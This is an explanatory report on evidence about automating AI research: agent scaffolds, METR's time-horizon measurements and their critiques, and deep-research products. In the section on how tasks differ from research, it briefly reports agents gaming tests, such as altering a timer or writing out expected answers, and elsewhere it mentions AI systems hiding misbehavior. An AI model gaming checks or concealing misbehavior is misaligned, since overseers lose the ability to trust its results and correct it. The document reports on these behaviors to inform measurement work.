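# Automating AI research: the evidence from AI agents and deep-research products

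## What automating AI research would mean

AI research and development (R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems, including research that makes them more capable, safer or more secure. Automating it means having AI systems do parts of that work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of automation, from a researcher using AI to suggest hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers carrying out every stage. The leading AI companies are somewhere in between and want to go further. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

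Much of the evidence on how far AI research has been automated comes from tests of agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Interpreting a good score takes some care, because research consists of many kinds of work and a test usually covers one or two of them.

### From an idea to a training run

The research group Epoch AI has tried to list the tasks that make up AI research. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) covers more than sixty tasks at a frontier AI company, in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The list is modeled on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks. The closest O\*NET entry to an AI researcher begins with "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an engineer does. Epoch AI wanted each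 task to be narrow enough to ask whether an AI system does it.

Suppose a model answers questions about long documents badly, and a researcher suspects that its training data contained too few long documents. In the *decide* phase, someone chooses to pursue this idea over others that need the same people and chips. In *design*, the team plans an experiment that trains several small models differing only in their share of long documents, and fixes in advance which test will count and how large a difference would be convincing. In *build*, the team writes scripts to collect and filter documents, changes the training program and creates a new test of long-document reading. In *run*, the team starts the training on a cluster of chips and keeps it going. Epoch AI also includes maintaining the hardware and keeping the models that customers use stable in this phase.

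Suppose the results come back mixed, with the long-document score up two points and the short-question score down one. To *analyze* them is to work out whether either change is real, what caused it, and whether it would hold in a model a hundred times larger. To *communicate* them is to write up the findings for the people in charge of the company's main training run, who must then decide again with far more compute at stake. If they agree, much of the cycle repeats at full scale, and engineers watch for bugs and unsafe behavior while the large model trains. OpenAI points out that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

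The phases differ a good deal in how quickly anyone can tell good work from bad. Writing a script that runs without crashing is a verifiable task, meaning that a computer can check success quickly and automatically. It may take months to tell whether choosing the long-document idea over another was wise, and nobody finds out how the rejected idea would have done. That choice takes research judgment, which is the ability to choose questions, interpret ambiguous results and tell important findings from unimportant ones.

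AI researchers have long expected verifiable work to be automated first. In 2024, all the participants in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* predicted that automation over the following five years would focus on coding and debugging rather than creating hypotheses or analyzing results. So far this looks roughly right. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its researchers' agents wrote in August 2026, though counting words understates planning because plans are shorter than code. But agents do worse at some coding than at some other research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports later OpenAI figures in which agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks in inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

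Epoch AI rated every task on its list from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person directs and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request under supervision, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI says the ratings are quite subjective. The list also describes research as people do it now, and some of that work might disappear. AI systems that exchange information differently may never need to write a memo of key takeaways, and they could make progress in ways that don't resemble any current workflow.

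### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it chooses an action, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats these steps until it stops. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that supplies the tools and instructions and manages the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If a researcher asks such an agent to find out why a test script crashes, the following happens.

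1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, and the researcher's request.
2. The model produces a response, which is either a message for the researcher or a request for a tool. Here it would probably request a command that runs the script.
3. The scaffold executes the command and appends the output, in this case an error message, to the prompt.
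4. The scaffold sends the longer prompt back to the model. The next response might request the file that the error message names, the one after that an edit to the file, and the one after that another run of the script.
5. When the model produces a message with no tool request in it, the loop ends and control returns to the researcher.

The loop stops when the model produces a closing message such as "I fixed the script", but nothing in the loop guarantees that the script works. Measuring an agent's performance therefore requires a separate check on the result, and no such check exists for much of research.

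The loop also makes long tasks hard in a way that short ones are not, because every tool result lengthens the prompt. If each of *n* steps adds about *k* tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), the scaffold sends roughly *kn*²/2 tokens in total. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so Codex can reuse earlier work and avoid most of the repeated computation. A harder limit is the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can handle in one call. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Bolin explains that Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter stand-in. The same model can therefore do better or worse on a long project depending on the scaffold, so a test result always reflects both the model and the scaffold.

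Deep-research products use the same kind of loop that coding agents use to change files and run programs, but they use it to search the web, read many sources and write a long cited report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced an early one, which took 5 to 30 minutes to produce a report. The company trained it on hard browsing and reasoning tasks by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. The model learned to plan a search, backtrack from dead ends and cite specific passages. It could also write short programs to plot data. OpenAI presented the product as a step toward novel scientific research, arguing that being able to synthesize knowledge is a prerequisite for creating it. That is plausible, but synthesizing knowledge is not enough to create it. In the long-document example, a deep-research product could find out what others have published about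 training on long texts, but somebody would still have to train the small models.

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. In OpenAI's *Computer use* guide, the scaffold sends the model a screenshot, and the model returns actions such as clicking, dragging or typing. The scaffold carries these out and sends back a new screenshot. Agents are built this way so that they can use programs made for people without a special connection for each one, according to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). The boundary with coding agents has since blurred, because OpenAI now also trains its models to write short scripts that control a browser. These scripts suit work with many repeated steps better than clicking does.

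### Three meanings of "human-competitive"

People who say that an AI system does research as well as a person can mean at least three things.

People who say that AI can automate AI research may mean that an agent matches an expert on one task, given equal time and compute. This is the easiest meaning to test, since both can be given the same problem and scored by the same rule. The expert's score is then the human baseline, which is the measured performance of skilled people on the same task under stated conditions. The result depends heavily on those conditions. With an eight-hour limit, for example, a person who has never seen the code loses much more of the time to getting started than an agent that reads quickly, so a longer limit might reverse the result.

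Or they may mean that experts accept the work, as when a reviewer passes a paper or a colleague adopts a piece of code. This test covers work that no automatic score can capture, but it depends on how carefully the reviewers check and how much people did beforehand. If a person chose the question and picked the best of forty drafts, that person deserves part of the credit for the acceptance.

In the most demanding sense, automating AI research means that AI systems could replace the labor of a research team. The systems would have to complete all six phases without the team, including those that no test covers. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model, which current tests can include, with coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. Replacement would also show up in different data. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track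 how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time, and how research spending divides between people and capital such as computers.

Success in one sense does not guarantee success in the others. An agent could beat experts on every scored task and still leave a team to make most of its hard decisions. Conversely, a great many cheap agents, each somewhat worse than a good researcher, might in principle do a team's work together.

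### Automation, uplift and acceleration

Automation, in the sense of Epoch AI's ratings, concerns who does a task. Uplift is how much faster or better people work with AI than without it. Acceleration is an increase in the rate at which AI capabilities themselves improve. It is easy to slide from one to the next, and a simple calculation shows why one shouldn't. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that goes to some kind of work, and suppose that agents make that work *s* times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

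$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If coding takes 40% of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster, the whole project goes about 1.56 times faster. Even if agents made coding instantaneous, the project would go only about 1.67 times faster, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before. Reports about the same team could therefore truthfully cite a tenfold speedup in coding or a 1.56-fold speedup in the whole project.

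Automating research tasks does not necessarily accelerate research, since researchers who finish their code sooner may just queue for the same chips. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. It thinks the overall pace of progress will probably lag behind its figures on coding and experiments. However, the calculation above assumes a fixed project, and cheap labor can change which projects people attempt. Agents might run checks that nobody had time for and catch a mistake before it reaches an expensive training run. Epoch AI also notes that AI would probably give researchers substantial uplift well before full automation.

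### The intern and the researcher

The significance of OpenAI's two research milestones depends on how the company defines them. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. When OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, it defined a research intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person a few days. The claim about task length is strong, but the words "well-defined" and "under human direction" leave the decide phase, and probably much of design, to people. OpenAI says its staff still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue,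 and choose whether to scale up a system.

The 2028 goal is vaguer. OpenAI describes an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend), but the description includes no threshold that an outsider could check. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, interprets the goal as a system that sets its own research questions and runs experiments with less human input. This interpretation is in Kahn's words rather than OpenAI's, but it is sensible, and such a system would move AI into the decide phase.

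Automating AI research matters mainly because it could create a feedback loop, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then improve their successors. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after full automation, it would be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Better software alone might then drive progress faster than society could prepare for it. The main hope for countering this danger is that the automated researchers could also work on safety. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees the need to build defensive systems as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though Kahn reports that he also hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. Much depends on whether safety research would speed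 up as much as other AI research. It might not, according to Chan and colleagues, because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehavior, and work that is hard to measure may be hard to accelerate. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems.

### The kinds of evidence

Existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering, as Chan and colleagues observe, so there is the most evidence about the build phase and much less about the decide phase. Other kinds of evidence fill some of the gaps.

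| Kind of evidence | Phases it mainly tests | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons: how long a task, in human expert time, a model can complete at a stated success rate | Build | Potential automation |
| Tests of deep-research products | Analyze (the reading of outside work), communicate | Potential automation |
| Tests of computer-use agents and paid digital work | None directly; general skills useful in run and communicate | Potential automation |
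| Machine-learning tasks scored against experts | Build, run, analyze | Matching an expert |
| Systems that run whole projects | Design through communicate, sometimes decide | Work that experts accept |
| Expert grading of research judgment | Decide, design, analyze | Work that experts accept |
| Experiments on people who work with AI | Mostly build | Uplift |
| Records from inside AI companies | All six, unevenly | Automation in practice, some uplift |
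| Models of the pace of progress | None; they combine the other evidence | Acceleration |

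## How long a task agents can complete

The time horizon is the best-known measure of what agents can do in the build phase. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is estimated to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the estimate comes from a fitted curve. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. By November 2026, the best models had horizons of about a work week.

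METR's number measures something narrower than whether an agent can now do a week of a researcher's work. The reason lies in how METR calculates it.

### Timing people and fitting a curve

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than a day. Typical instructions are "implement this function" or "train this classifier", according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two Berkeley statisticians who reanalyzed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each task comes with a program that scores the result.

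METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these baseliners as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and about four people typically attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks in the suite that Nguyen and Fithian studied, METR had no valid measurement (for instance, because too few people had succeeded) and used an expert's estimate instead.

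To test an agent, METR connects a model to a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks, and then starts six independent runs of every task in the main suite. Each run either passes or fails. METR uses software and staff to check for signs of reward hacking, or getting a high score by a route the task's author did not intend, and reviewers change the score where they find it.

METR now has a human time and a set of passes and failures for every task, and it fits a logistic curve for each model. If *p*(*t*) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve is

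$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The number α reflects how capable the model is, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the task length *t* at which the probability of success is one half. The left side is then zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the odds of success are four to one.

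These two horizons determine the whole curve. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. Going from 1.5 to 12 hours takes three doublings, and the odds of success fall from 4 (80%) to 1 (50%), so each doubling multiplies the odds by about 0.63, the cube root of one quarter. A 48-hour task is two doublings beyond 12 hours, so the odds are about 0.40 and the chance of success is 0.40/1.40, or about 28%.

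This decline is much gentler than it would be if an agent had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work. In that case, a 12-hour horizon at 50% would imply a success rate of only 6% at 48 hours, and an 80% horizon of nearly four hours instead of 1.5. The model in the example therefore fails on more short tasks, and should succeed on more long ones, than it would with a constant rate of mistakes, probably because length is only part of what makes a task hard for an agent.

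GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% horizon doesn't mean that every task of that length has an even chance of success. This limits how much running an agent repeatedly can make up for its unreliability. Five independent attempts with a 28% chance of success each would produce at least one success 81% of the time, which would be very useful wherever a computer can recognize success. But if the agent always fails on a third of the tasks, repeated attempts can't raise its success rate above two thirds.

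Two misreadings of the number are common. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repeating a task also doesn't make it longer, so METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By a long task, METR means something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

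### From four minutes to a work week

The March 2025 paper used a suite now known as Time Horizon 1.0. Its 170 tasks were 66 single steps that take people up to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks from METR's HCAST collection that take them from about a minute to 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates each model's horizon without using its release date, so the method does not force the trend to be exponential.

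By the end of 2025 the suite was running short of hard tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged it to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also removed or repaired tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to reward-hack. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Some of the results follow, in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

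| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between the two columns, though the model was the same, mostly because the tasks changed and results vary randomly between runs. The new suite also shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 days (interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161), because it lowered the older models' horizons and raised the newer ones'. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. Doubling every 131 days multiplies the horizon by about 7 in a year, and doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. METR thinks the added tasks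 probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

METR moved to new testing software at the same time, which made it possible to check how much the scaffold affects the results. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes under the old software to 164 under the new, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR found statistically significant differences for two of the five models it compared, o3 and GPT-4o, and judged that the change of software explained only a small share of the revisions. The scaffold affects the measured horizon, but it can't account for growth from minutes to hours.

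The larger suite was adequate for only a few months. In February 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. When a model has few failures even on the longest tasks, its horizon is close to or beyond the longest task length in the suite, and a few results can change the estimate a lot. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

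METR published its next version on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which notes that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite, Time Horizon 2, includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR thinks would take people far longer than the old ones. The update also tested judgment separately, and models did worse at it than at coding.

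*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the results: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year. This doubling time, about 110 days, lies between the two recent estimates from Time Horizon 1.1, so it is not good evidence that growth has slowed or sped up further. The work-week level also fits the earlier record. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to 40 hours takes about three doublings, or a little under eleven months at the new rate, and Opus 4.5 was about a year old by then. But "a work week" is a round figure from the press, and given how wide the intervals had become on the previous suite, an error of a factor of two in either direction would not be surprising.

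### The quality of the human times

A time horizon of 40 hours refers to tasks that take people 40 hours, and the harshest criticism of METR's method concerns the people it timed. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the data on human times are so poor that the results support almost no conclusion. METR recruited these people mainly through its employees' professional contacts. The original analysis used 286 successful attempts at HCAST tasks, or about three per task, and some people did several tasks. METR paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus, so Witkin thinks most people would have earned more by working slowly.

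The most telling evidence in Witkin's article comes from METR itself. METR gave its baseliners some real issues from its own code, and the engineers who maintained that code solved them 5 to 18 times faster than the baseliners did. When METR watched recordings of 50 baseline attempts, it found that on short tasks people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

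METR largely accepts this point. It says that its times are probably too long for an expert who knows the job, and that a two-hour task is best understood as two hours for a new hire or a freelance contractor with little context. This greatly affects what the horizon implies about research. If the ratio from METR's own code held everywhere, a task that takes a baseliner 40 hours would take an insider between two and eight. It surely doesn't hold everywhere, since the sample was small and some tasks need little background. Still, a company that wants to automate its researchers' work has to compare agents with people who have worked on its code for years.

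METR's main defense is that the trend can be right even if the level is wrong. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, but the ratio between any two horizons would stay the same, and so would the doubling time. A tenfold error would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about two years if horizons double every seven months, or about one year if they double every 3.6 months.

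Witkin replies that the errors are probably not uniform. Experts have little room to go faster on very short tasks, but they may finish long ones in much less time. If so, METR overstates the length of long tasks relative to short ones, and the true growth is slower. This is a good objection, and a rough calculation shows its possible effect. If experts were no faster than baseliners on one-minute tasks but ten times faster on 1,000-minute tasks, with the gap widening steadily in between, a thousandfold increase in task length on METR's scale would be a hundredfold increase on the experts' scale. The doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 5.4 months. Growth would still be exponential and fast, but at about 4.7 times a year instead of ten.

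In late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested several of these worries in the LessWrong forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR calculates its intervals by randomly resampling tasks, groups of similar tasks and runs, but treats the human times as exact. Witkin had predicted that intervals for those times would be enormous. When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole analysis, the horizons' intervals widened by only 14%. This makes sense because chance errors on individual tasks partly cancel out over a large suite.

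Errors that all point the same way do not cancel out. In the same analysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two baseliners changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a true horizon of 40 hours could be measured as 17 hours or 92. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

ErnestScribbler also found a bias in the opposite direction from the one Witkin described. METR counts only the people who succeeded, and on a hard task these tend to be the fast ones. If two people finish a task in six and eight hours while two others give up after twenty, METR records about seven hours, though a typical person would evidently need longer. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. So the published horizons are not obviously too long on balance, at least as a measure of what contractors can do.

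The reanalysis could not rule out every error that changes with task length. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, their times on those tasks would be too short, and the real trend would be steeper than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this. If the times on long tasks are instead too long, as Witkin suggests, the real trend would be shallower. Measured times are also scarcest for the long tasks that matter most for current models. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26.

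On the whole, the reanalysis supports METR on the trend in time horizons and Witkin on their level, though both sides still lack good data on long tasks. Witkin's conclusion that the graph "cannot be saved" goes too far. Uncertainty by a factor of two or three is serious when someone quotes a horizon in hours, but it is small compared with the increase from four minutes to a work week, a factor of about 600.

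### How much depends on the curve

Even with perfect human times, the horizon would depend on the statistical model that turns passes and failures into a curve. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time humans take makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that assumption with a flexible curve shared by all the AI models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

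This mostly affects how to interpret earlier growth. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025, so the best models crossed the flat stretch between those dates. Some of the growth in that period probably required less improvement than the chart suggests. Growth since then has been in a range where human time is a better guide to difficulty, which if anything makes the recent gains more impressive. Nobody yet knows whether the trend will hold for tasks that take people several weeks.

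A shortage of tasks makes the choice of curve matter more. According to the critique *How to game the METR plot*, the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Solving one more of them would raise a model's success rate in that range by seven percentage points. As models solved more of the tasks in the suites, analysis choices came to matter more for the newest models than for older ones. METR (2026) reported in March that it had fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

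The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% one. METR (2026) explains that the logistic curve has too few parameters to fit the top and the bottom separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve can become flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can go down even though the model hasn't become worse at anything. METR says that a more flexible curve would be better and that it chose the simple one partly so that people could understand it. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of ten.

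At higher success rates, the simple curve gives absurd estimates, such as a 99% horizon of about 44 seconds for the model with horizons of 12 and 1.5 hours. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. This leaves a gap in the evidence about research, because some research work needs high reliability. A team can tolerate an agent that fails on half of its exploratory scripts, but a mistake in a large training run can waste weeks of computing.

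The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons, but it describes only past progress. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four different growth models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The models fit the past data about equally well but give very different forecasts, so choosing among them requires something other than METR's data.

### From tidy tasks to research

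Even if the horizons are roughly right for the tasks in the suite, whether they carry over to research depends on how closely research resembles those tasks. METR's original paper lists several ways the tasks differ from ordinary work. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended a task can be. No task involves interacting with other people or agents. Few require careful use of a scarce resource, a single mistake is rarely serious, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

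AI research has most of the features that METR's suite lacks. In the long-document example from the previous section, the researcher has to share a limited number of chips with colleagues, and someone may change the training program halfway through the project. A bug in the document filter may go unnoticed until the training run is over and the money is spent. By contrast, an agent in METR's suite can usually run the script again and check the result.

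METR tried to measure how much this matters by rating its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. No model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result. That figure is out of date, because those models had horizons of about an hour at most, and it exaggerates the effect of messiness if the messier tasks were also longer. But METR has since found another sign of the same problem. Agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test, since code can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain.

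Agents also sometimes appear to succeed by cheating. An agent told to make a program faster might alter the timer, or write out the expected answer instead of computing it. METR's reviewers look for such runs and rescore them as failures, which shortens the horizon. The suite has so few very long tasks that missing two or three cheats could noticeably lengthen a leading model's horizon. Models may also have memorized some answers. Witkin traced 35 of the groups of similar HCAST tasks in the original suite and found that 11 had public solutions, which models could have seen in training. Like undetected cheating, memorization would make the horizon too long, and it would distort the trend if newer models had memorized more than older ones.

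So far, the exponential growth does not appear to be limited to software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives rougher estimates for scientific questions, self-driving, computer use and other areas that point toward a similar trend, though METR calls each individual result noisy. The horizons themselves varied a great deal between domains, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model with a horizon of a week on software could therefore have one of minutes on something else. Gaps this large could easily exist within AI research as well.

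The horizon may also understate what agents can do. Cotra points to agents that have written a web browser and a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than expected from the agents' horizons at the time. These projects had unusually exact specifications, and Cotra estimates that agents already had horizons of more than a hundred hours on such work in March 2026. Parts of AI research have similarly exact specifications, such as rewriting a working program to run faster while giving the same output.

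Cotra also wonders whether time horizons are still meaningful for very long tasks. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month's work is easier to divide, and a project that takes years of labor nearly always consists of smaller pieces that different people can do at once. If all long projects were like that, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size, with some agents assigning the work and others carrying it out. Agents cost little and don't tire, so they can keep far more detailed records than a human team would, which should help with the handoffs.

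Cotra doubts that dividing a long project into smaller tasks would work completely, because people on a project benefit from an understanding of the whole that isn't in the written plan. Dividing a six-month project well enough that workers without that understanding could finish it might take two months. Research is probably harder to divide than most software, because the result of one experiment often changes which experiment is worth doing next.

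## Deep-research products

Researchers also need to find out what others already know. In the long-document example, someone has to check whether other teams have trained models on more long texts, how they did it and what happened. METR's suite contains little of this work, but companies build deep-research products specifically for it.

Google released one of the first deep-research products, Gemini Deep Research, in December 2024, and OpenAI followed in February 2025. OpenAI's product ran on a version of o3, an early reasoning model. It correctly answered 26.6% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in more than 100 subjects, while o1, an older model without web access, correctly answered 9.1%. OpenAI warned that the product could invent facts, mistake rumors for authoritative information and fail to convey uncertainty. On expert-level tasks, OpenAI found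 that the product's success rate was more closely related to a task's estimated economic value than to the hours a person would need. Human time may therefore be a worse guide to difficulty on these tasks than on METR's coding tasks.

The current products give users more control. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users can edit the research plan before the search begins, restrict the search to chosen websites, connect private document stores and interrupt the work to change its focus. OpenAI replaced the original o3 and o4-mini models with GPT-5.2 in early 2026 (The Decoder, *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*) and now uses its latest models by default. Google offers a faster agent and a more thorough one. The more thorough agent uses extra computation to search and revise repeatedly, according to Haas and Tadepalli's *Deep Research Max* (2026). Both agents can run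 code, draw charts and search a company's own data.

### From a question to a report

Google's agent plans its steps, writes search queries, evaluates the results and works out what information is still missing, according to Techzine's *Google enhances Gemini Deep Research with Interactions API*. Neither Google nor OpenAI has said much about how their agents work in detail. The LongCat Team at the Chinese company Meituan gives a fuller account of its own system, LongCat-DeepResearch, in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026).

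1. Three planning agents each search the web briefly and propose a plan. Another agent merges the proposals, a critic looks for missing questions, and a reviser adds them. The finished plan lists what every section should cover and where to start looking.
2. A separate agent researches each section, and all of them work at the same time. Each one sees the whole plan, searches and reads until it has enough evidence, and writes its section with citations.
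3. The scaffold joins the sections in order.
4. An editing agent reads the whole draft, looks for repetition and contradictions, and decides which section should keep the repeated material. Other agents then revise the individual sections.

This division of labor helps with the limited context window. If one agent did everything, its search results, reasoning and draft would have to share one window, and compressing them might remove a detail that later turned out to matter. Early findings could also steer every later search. In LongCat-DeepResearch, each agent keeps only the material for its own section and writes the finished text directly from it, so no separate writer has to rely on a summary.

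In one recorded run, the user asked for a review of methods for managing investment portfolios. The critic flagged that the plan left out "Deep Portfolio Theory", a machine-learning approach, and the finished report included a passage on it. But the report omitted other topics that the graders expected, such as CPPI, a rule for protecting a portfolio against losses. The later steps don't revise the plan, so a topic that the planners miss is likely to be missing from the report too.

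Meituan tested how much each part of its scaffold contributes. Replacing the planning team with one planner and a reviser lowered scores on two long-report tests by 4.0 and 4.7 points, while removing the editors lowered them by only 0.1 and 1.1. With the same older model, the whole scaffold raised the average score on three tests from 47 to 58, and switching to a newer model added only another four points.

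### Learning to search

Training a search agent with reinforcement learning requires questions, a way to score the answers, and something to search. Because training rewards successful attempts, nobody has to show the model when to abandon an unproductive search. If attempts that change direction succeed more often, the model learns to do so.

Searching makes training deep-research models expensive. A single attempt can take hundreds of searches, and web search companies charge for them and limit their rate. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues replaced the live web with a simulated one. They had an agent explore a collection of documents, write questions from what it found, and write a way to score the answers. They then guessed what a model in training would search for and downloaded the relevant pages in advance. This cut the cost of searching from $4,548 to $17.52 and the wait during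 each attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8. On the live web, models trained this way did at least as well as models trained with live search.

Chen and colleagues' final model has only 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but its average score over ten tests was within a point of that of a model nearly 100 times its size. They also found that a model trained with a worse search tool searched more persistently and did better on the live web.

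Training models to write long reports is harder because the reports have no single correct answer. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) explains that developers therefore use rubrics, which divide the quality of a report into criteria that a grader can check. A rubric for the long-document question might require the report to state what share of long texts each earlier team used. This makes report writing partly verifiable, but the model learns to satisfy whatever is in the rubric. If the rubric rewards coverage and nobody checks the facts, a model could learn to write long, confident reports with mistakes.

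### Answers that are hard to find

BrowseComp, which OpenAI introduced in April 2025, tests an agent's ability to find obscure facts. It has 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check, according to LLM Stats' *BrowseComp Long Context 128k*. A question in this style might ask for the title of a workshop paper, given only that it compared four translation models, that its two authors later founded a company, and that one of them had once written about chess. Each clue fits too many papers or people for a simple search to work, but once an agent has a candidate, it can check it against all the clues.

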